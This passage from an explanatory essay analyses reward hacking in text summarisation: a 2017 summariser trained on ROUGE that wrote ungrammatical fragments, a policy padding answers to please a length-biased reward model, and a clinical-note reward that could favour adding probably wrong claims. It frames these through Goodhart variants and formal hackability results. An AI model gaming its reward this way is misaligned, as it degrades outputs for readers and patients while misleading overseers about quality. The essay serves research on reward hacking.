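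Poor references probably contributed too. Some came from Reddit and others from an early OpenAI model. Likelihood training on them lowered the 3B model's GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59, so they were presumably worse than what the model could already write. More overlap with such references does not improve a summary much. The ROUGE-L reward also rose by only 0.05 during training, so the model may not have learned much from it.

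The worst gaming in this experiment came from the learned reward. The 3B reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, and after 60 steps the policy was writing up to the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 rated these answers higher on average than those of any other trained model, but the human raters put them well below the starting model's.

Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues at IBM (2025) compared several overlap metrics as rewards in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*. They trained a model with about 2 billion parameters to answer written questions about passages from audiobooks. The table shows how each version scored on four of the metrics.

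| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 40.88 | 65.13 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.90 | 68.56 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 68.87 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 68.68 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| GRPO, METEOR | 37.69 | 66.99 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it, and training on one metric usually lowered the others, by uneven amounts. Training on BLEU gave ROUGE scores within a point of the best, but training on ROUGE left the model below the likelihood-trained version on both BLEU and METEOR. Elmakies and colleagues did not report answer lengths, but the ROUGE-trained models may have written shorter answers, which BLEU penalises through its brevity penalty and METEOR through its emphasis on recall. Shorter answers would also fit the F1 threshold derived earlier. At an F1 of 0.69, adding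 a word raises the expected score only if it has at least a 34% chance of matching, so there is less incentive to pad than there was in 2017.

They chose BLEU partly because it had the best average across all the metrics. Without human ratings, this shows only that BLEU is a good compromise among overlap metrics. They also found that training without a KL penalty diverged, especially on larger datasets, so the old safeguards were still needed even with a stronger starting model.

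N-gram overlap can be unreliable even for comparing finished models. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models write peer reviews of scientific papers and compared them with human reviews. An open model with 30 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-5.2 on BLEU and ROUGE, but on a newer metric of semantic relevance, GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 and the open model 0.79. Su and colleagues therefore left overlap out of their reward and used a semantic similarity score, along with checks on format and citations.

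### Summarisation since 2025

Some researchers still train summarisation models directly on ROUGE. *LexLattice* (2026) describes an extractive system for several languages that chooses whole paragraphs until it reaches a word limit. Its reward is the average of three ROUGE F1 scores. For each document, it samples four summaries and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the other three. It rescales rewards separately for each language because typical ROUGE scores differ between languages. Like Chen and Bansal's extractor, the system can't learn to write fragments, although the word limit may cut the last paragraph short.

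Training can raise an abstractive system's ROUGE scores even when the reward doesn't use reference summaries. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) rewards a summary for agreeing with the model's other attempts at the same article. On XSum, this raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L from 0.361 to 0.419, but a Mistral model's only from 0.230 to 0.243. The model can't learn the references' quirks from this reward, but it could still learn to make its summaries more alike, which would raise their agreement whether or not they improved. The paper also reports that some training with references over-optimised the score used as the reward without improving ROUGE-L.

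Other recent systems use different rewards or evaluation methods. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) trains a 7B model on CNN/Daily Mail with several equally weighted rewards and evaluates it mainly with UniEval, which automatically scores coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance separately. Ichihara and colleagues showed that equally weighted rewards can still have unequal influence. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards summaries for covering the right topics at a suitable length.

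All these summarisation results are automatic scores. Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues report human ratings of overlap-trained models, but for other tasks, and in both papers the raters were authors. These ratings cannot show how readers would judge an abstractive summariser trained on ROUGE with current methods.

*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) keeps the reference but compares claims instead of words. The model writes a medical note from a conversation between a doctor and a patient, GPT-4o extracts the claims in the note, and the reward is their F1 score against the claims in a reference. A paraphrase can get full credit, and adding a stray "and" doesn't increase the reward. But the reward is still an F1 score, so roughly the same threshold applies. At an F1 of 0.6, adding a claim raises the reward on average if the claim has more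 than a 30% chance of matching the reference. A model could therefore raise its reward by adding claims that are probably wrong to a patient's notes.

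## Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

Goodhart's law states that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it, but it doesn't explain why. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one mechanism may not address another. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four often occur together, and this seems to have happened with the 2017 summariser.

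### Lucky matches

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some random error. Selecting the highest scores then also selects for errors that happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

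Overlap scores involve plenty of luck. If the reference headline contains "dip", a headline with "dip" will outscore an equally good one with "fall". Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a high score is real. If the score $s$ is the sum of true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] - \bar{X} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,(s - \bar{s}),$$

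where the bars mark averages. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a quarter of any gain in score is a gain in quality.

The fraction is probably lower for ROUGE. In the 2020 experiment, ROUGE agreed with labellers on 57.7% of pairs of summaries from the smaller likelihood-trained model. For normally distributed quantities, this implies a correlation of 0.24. The fraction in the formula is the square of that, about 6%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since labellers also make mistakes.

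The fraction may be small, but it is positive, so under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality. Lucky matches can therefore explain why a gain in ROUGE brings so little improvement, but not why the summaries got worse. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that Goodhart's law is about things going wrong unexpectedly, not about unavoidable error of this kind.

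### Text outside the tested range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolating beyond the data. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the relationship changes at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. In the other, the proxy was always too simple, but nobody notices while the factors it leaves out hardly vary.

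ROUGE fits the second description. It does not score grammar directly. Grammar varied little among the mostly extractive systems in ROUGE's early tests, but it varied a great deal in the 2017 model's text.

The name "extremal" is slightly misleading here, because the model's text was unusual but its scores were not extreme. Fluent summarisers later scored higher on ROUGE-1. Capping the reward at the level of good existing systems would therefore not have prevented the problem.

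Gao and colleagues think this mechanism caused most of the decline in their own experiments. In their formula for reinforcement learning, they attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to extremal Goodhart. They attribute the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score to the regressional kind. They then consider what happens if a team collects fresh human judgments and retrains the reward model, so that training consists of $k$ equal rounds. If the constants stay the same and the distances simply add up, the formula gains a term in $\log k$:

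$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Retraining on new judgments would therefore recover some of the extremal loss but none of the regressional loss. The team did not test this prediction. New judgments are unlikely to help with ROUGE, because it is a fixed formula and cannot be retrained.

### Words that accompany good content

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, which they call metric manipulation, a teacher changes the grades on a test, so the grades go up even though the pupils have learned nothing.

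Overlap and quality have a common cause. A writer who has understood a story picks out its main facts, so the summary is informative and shares many words with the reference. The fragments in the 2017 model's Jenson Button summary contained the matching words but didn't convey the facts. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for learned rewards. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative.

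Pure metric manipulation changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when someone changes a pupil's grade but not what the pupil knows. The stray fragments did affect the goal, because they made the summaries harder to read. Causal Goodhart explains how the fragments could add n-gram matches without adding content, but the harm to readability needs a further explanation.

Manheim and Garrabrant limit the causal category to interventions, where someone changes the system instead of selecting among its outputs. Best-of-N sampling only selects, so by their definition the decline it produces with ROUGE cannot be causal. They add that the same mistake about causes can produce an extremal failure under selection and a causal one under intervention. The category therefore depends partly on the method of optimisation, so one flaw in ROUGE may belong to both.

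### Whether a policy can be an adversary

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the metric. Sometimes the agent exploits the metric to pursue a goal it already had. The 2017 policy had no goal before training and no information about what the researchers would do with its scores. Gao and colleagues also rule out this mechanism in their experiments, arguing that their models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies. Mu and Lim set out to fool the metric, so their broken text is an adversarial case, although it looks much like the end of the Button summary.

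Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the incentive gives the agent its goal. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training a policy on ROUGE is similar if we treat the reward as the policy's goal. But they describe the normal cobra effect as an agent manipulating a metric, so calling the policy an agent changes who did the manipulating, while the mechanism remains causal.

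There is little reason to treat the summariser as an adversary. An adversary might hide its behaviour from the people checking it, but every rater could see the fragments.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that does not depend on the mechanism or on anyone's aims. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward and average true reward of a policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

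$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Here $\pi$ is the likelihood-trained model of Paulus and colleagues, and $\pi'$ is the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The first condition holds because ROUGE-L rose. The second depends on what counts as true quality, which nobody measured directly. If true quality combines only readability and relevance, the condition holds under any weighting, because both ratings fell. If it also includes faithfulness, which the raters did not score, we have to assume that any gain in faithfulness did not outweigh both losses, which seems safe for text that ends in stray conjunctions.

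*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also applies the definition to a set of two policies. Whether a metric counts as hackable can depend on which policies are in the set. ROUGE-L and both ratings rose together from the likelihood-trained model to the mixed one, so ROUGE-L is unhackable relative to those two policies.

For the set of all possible policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. It isn't enough for them to agree about individual outputs. Suppose a policy can write a good, a fair or a bad summary, with these invented rewards:

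| | Good | Fair | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the three summaries in the same order. A policy that writes the good summary half the time and the bad one half the time averages 0.5 on each reward. A policy that always writes the fair one averages 0.8 on the proxy and 0.3 on the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Language models sample their words from a distribution, so they can easily be mixed policies like the first.

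By this standard, ROUGE and almost any learned reward model are hackable, so the definition cannot show that one is worse than the other. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would be very unlikely to find, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The evidence from 2017 is stronger than the definition requires, because ordinary training led from the better policy to the worse one.

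### Readability as the missing attribute

Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. This reward never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A reward that covers only the attic makes this mistake, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

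Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when leaving something out of a reward causes harm under sustained optimisation. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still lower that attribute to raise a rewarded one.

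People end up worse off if two further conditions hold. First, going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or requires more resources. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes total value below any chosen level, whatever method the robot uses.

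An invented example shows the pattern. Suppose a summary's value is $m + r$, where $m$ is the content measured by overlap and $r$ is readability, and suppose that $m^2 + r^2$ cannot exceed 100. A model that starts with $m = 2.8$ and $r = 9.6$ has a value of 12.4. As training on $m$ alone moves the model along this limit, the value rises to 14.1, where $m$ and $r$ are equal, and then falls to 10 when $r$ reaches zero. Scialom and colleagues interpret the 2017 result in much the same way, suggesting that the system may gain ROUGE but lose what its language model had learned from the likelihood loss.

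The assumptions only partly fit the summariser. A copy of the reference summary would get the highest possible ROUGE score and usually read well, so high overlap and good grammar do not inherently conflict. They conflict here because the model has to predict what the reference contains, so finishing a sentence can lower its expected F1.

The model also assumes that people value whatever the reward covers, but readers value relevance, not the word overlap that is supposed to measure it. In 2017, ratings for both relevance and readability fell. A missing attribute cannot explain the fall in relevance unless raters gave summaries lower relevance scores because they were hard to read. It seems more likely that ROUGE both leaves out readability and measures relevance badly.

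The theorem's conclusion about unlimited losses doesn't apply here either, because a summary can be useless or misleading but not infinitely bad. The theorem also describes optimisation that continues to the limit, whereas training stopped far short of the highest possible score. A weaker version of the conclusion does apply, because training can make summaries worse, replacing a passable one from the starting model with an unreadable one.

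Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the robot keeps the attributes missing from its reward constant. Chen and Bansal's summariser approximates this for grammar within sentences, because reinforcement learning could not alter the network that wrote them. People can also revise the reward repeatedly so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time relative to the resources they require. For a fluent starting model, the attribute to cover might be relevance, and once fragments appeared it would be readability. The guarantee for this method holds only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond.

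### When a KL penalty fails

The reward-only model of 2017 had no KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a penalty can fail completely if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies are almost identical to the starting model and have an enormous average reward, but are no better in true quality.

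Suppose the chance that an output's reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$ for large $t$. Outputs with a reward above 1,000 then occur once in a billion samples. A policy that produces them once in a thousand samples, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least about 1. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces outputs with a reward above a million once in a million samples, the gain is as large and the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before.

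Heavy-tailed errors can also cause Goodhart failures without a KL penalty. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

ROUGE does not meet this condition, because a score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can still take large enough values, but a perfect ROUGE-L score is only 2.8 times the likelihood-trained model's average. Pinsker's inequality also limits the gain. A policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is $D$ nats can raise the average of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A policy within 0.0002 nats can therefore gain at most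 one ROUGE point, but at 2 nats the limit is 1, which is no restriction because the score cannot rise by more than 1 anyway.

A bounded score thus rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the paper's sense, but it does not guarantee good summaries. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality is unbounded and independent of the error, and that neither has a heavy tail. A score limited to 1 cannot meet these conditions, since unbounded quality plus an independent error would produce unbounded scores. Independence also fails for the summariser, because the same fragments that earned undeserved matches made the text worse. Kwa's team thinks this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though the open reward models that Kwa's team tested appeared to have light tails.

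One of their experiments suggests that a KL penalty helps against text the starting model is very unlikely to write. They searched for strings of tokens that a reward model scored highly. A policy that wrote the best string they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from its starting model and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so a penalty would easily prevent this. But the penalty would have done much less to discourage fragments like those that the likelihood-trained summariser of Paulus and colleagues already wrote.

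### Objections to the word "gaming"

One could object that the summariser did exactly what it was trained to do, since Paulus and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-L and its ROUGE-L scores rose. On this view, calling this "gaming" blames the model for its designers' poor choice of objective and wrongly implies that a network trained on news articles was cunning.

Neither Krakovna's definition of specification gaming nor the definition of hackable rewards mentions the system's intent, so a system can meet either one without cunning. Skalse and colleagues also report a distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that generates its reward. They consider the boundary imprecise, but the summariser was clearly gaming its reward, since its outputs had no effect on the scoring program.

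The word also marks a difference that researchers cared about in practice. When Chen and Bansal compared their system with earlier ones, they left out the reward-only model's scores because Paulus and colleagues had reported its poor readability. They evidently did not regard its high score as a result to beat, though they would have kept a high score from a merely mediocre summariser.

However, calling the failure "gaming" does not explain it, and the objection is right that the fault began with the objective. Böhm and colleagues found that ROUGE is poor at picking out good individual summaries. But a badly chosen objective is only part of the explanation, because the mixed version trained on the same reward and got the best ratings. Choosing a better reward reduces the problem without removing it, since nearly every practical reward is hackable in the strict sense.

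### Whether reinforcement learning is to blame

Another objection is that the metric was adequate and reinforcement learning itself made the text worse. Policy gradients are noisy and give every word in a sample the same credit, so they might damage a model's grammar whatever the reward.

The best-of-N experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is evidence that this failure does not require reinforcement learning. They used none, and quality still declined once selection for ROUGE became strong enough. Sjöbergh, and later Mu and Lim, provided more direct evidence about the metric by designing bad text that scored highly on ROUGE, also without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also leave text readable when the reward is different, as it did in Roit and colleagues' entailment experiment.

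The training method still affects how severe the damage is, because reinforcement learning can make a model regularly produce fragments that it used to produce only occasionally, which best-of-N cannot do. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods at the same average reward, but they used a learned reward rather than ROUGE. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2017 drop in readability another method would have caused at the same ROUGE score.
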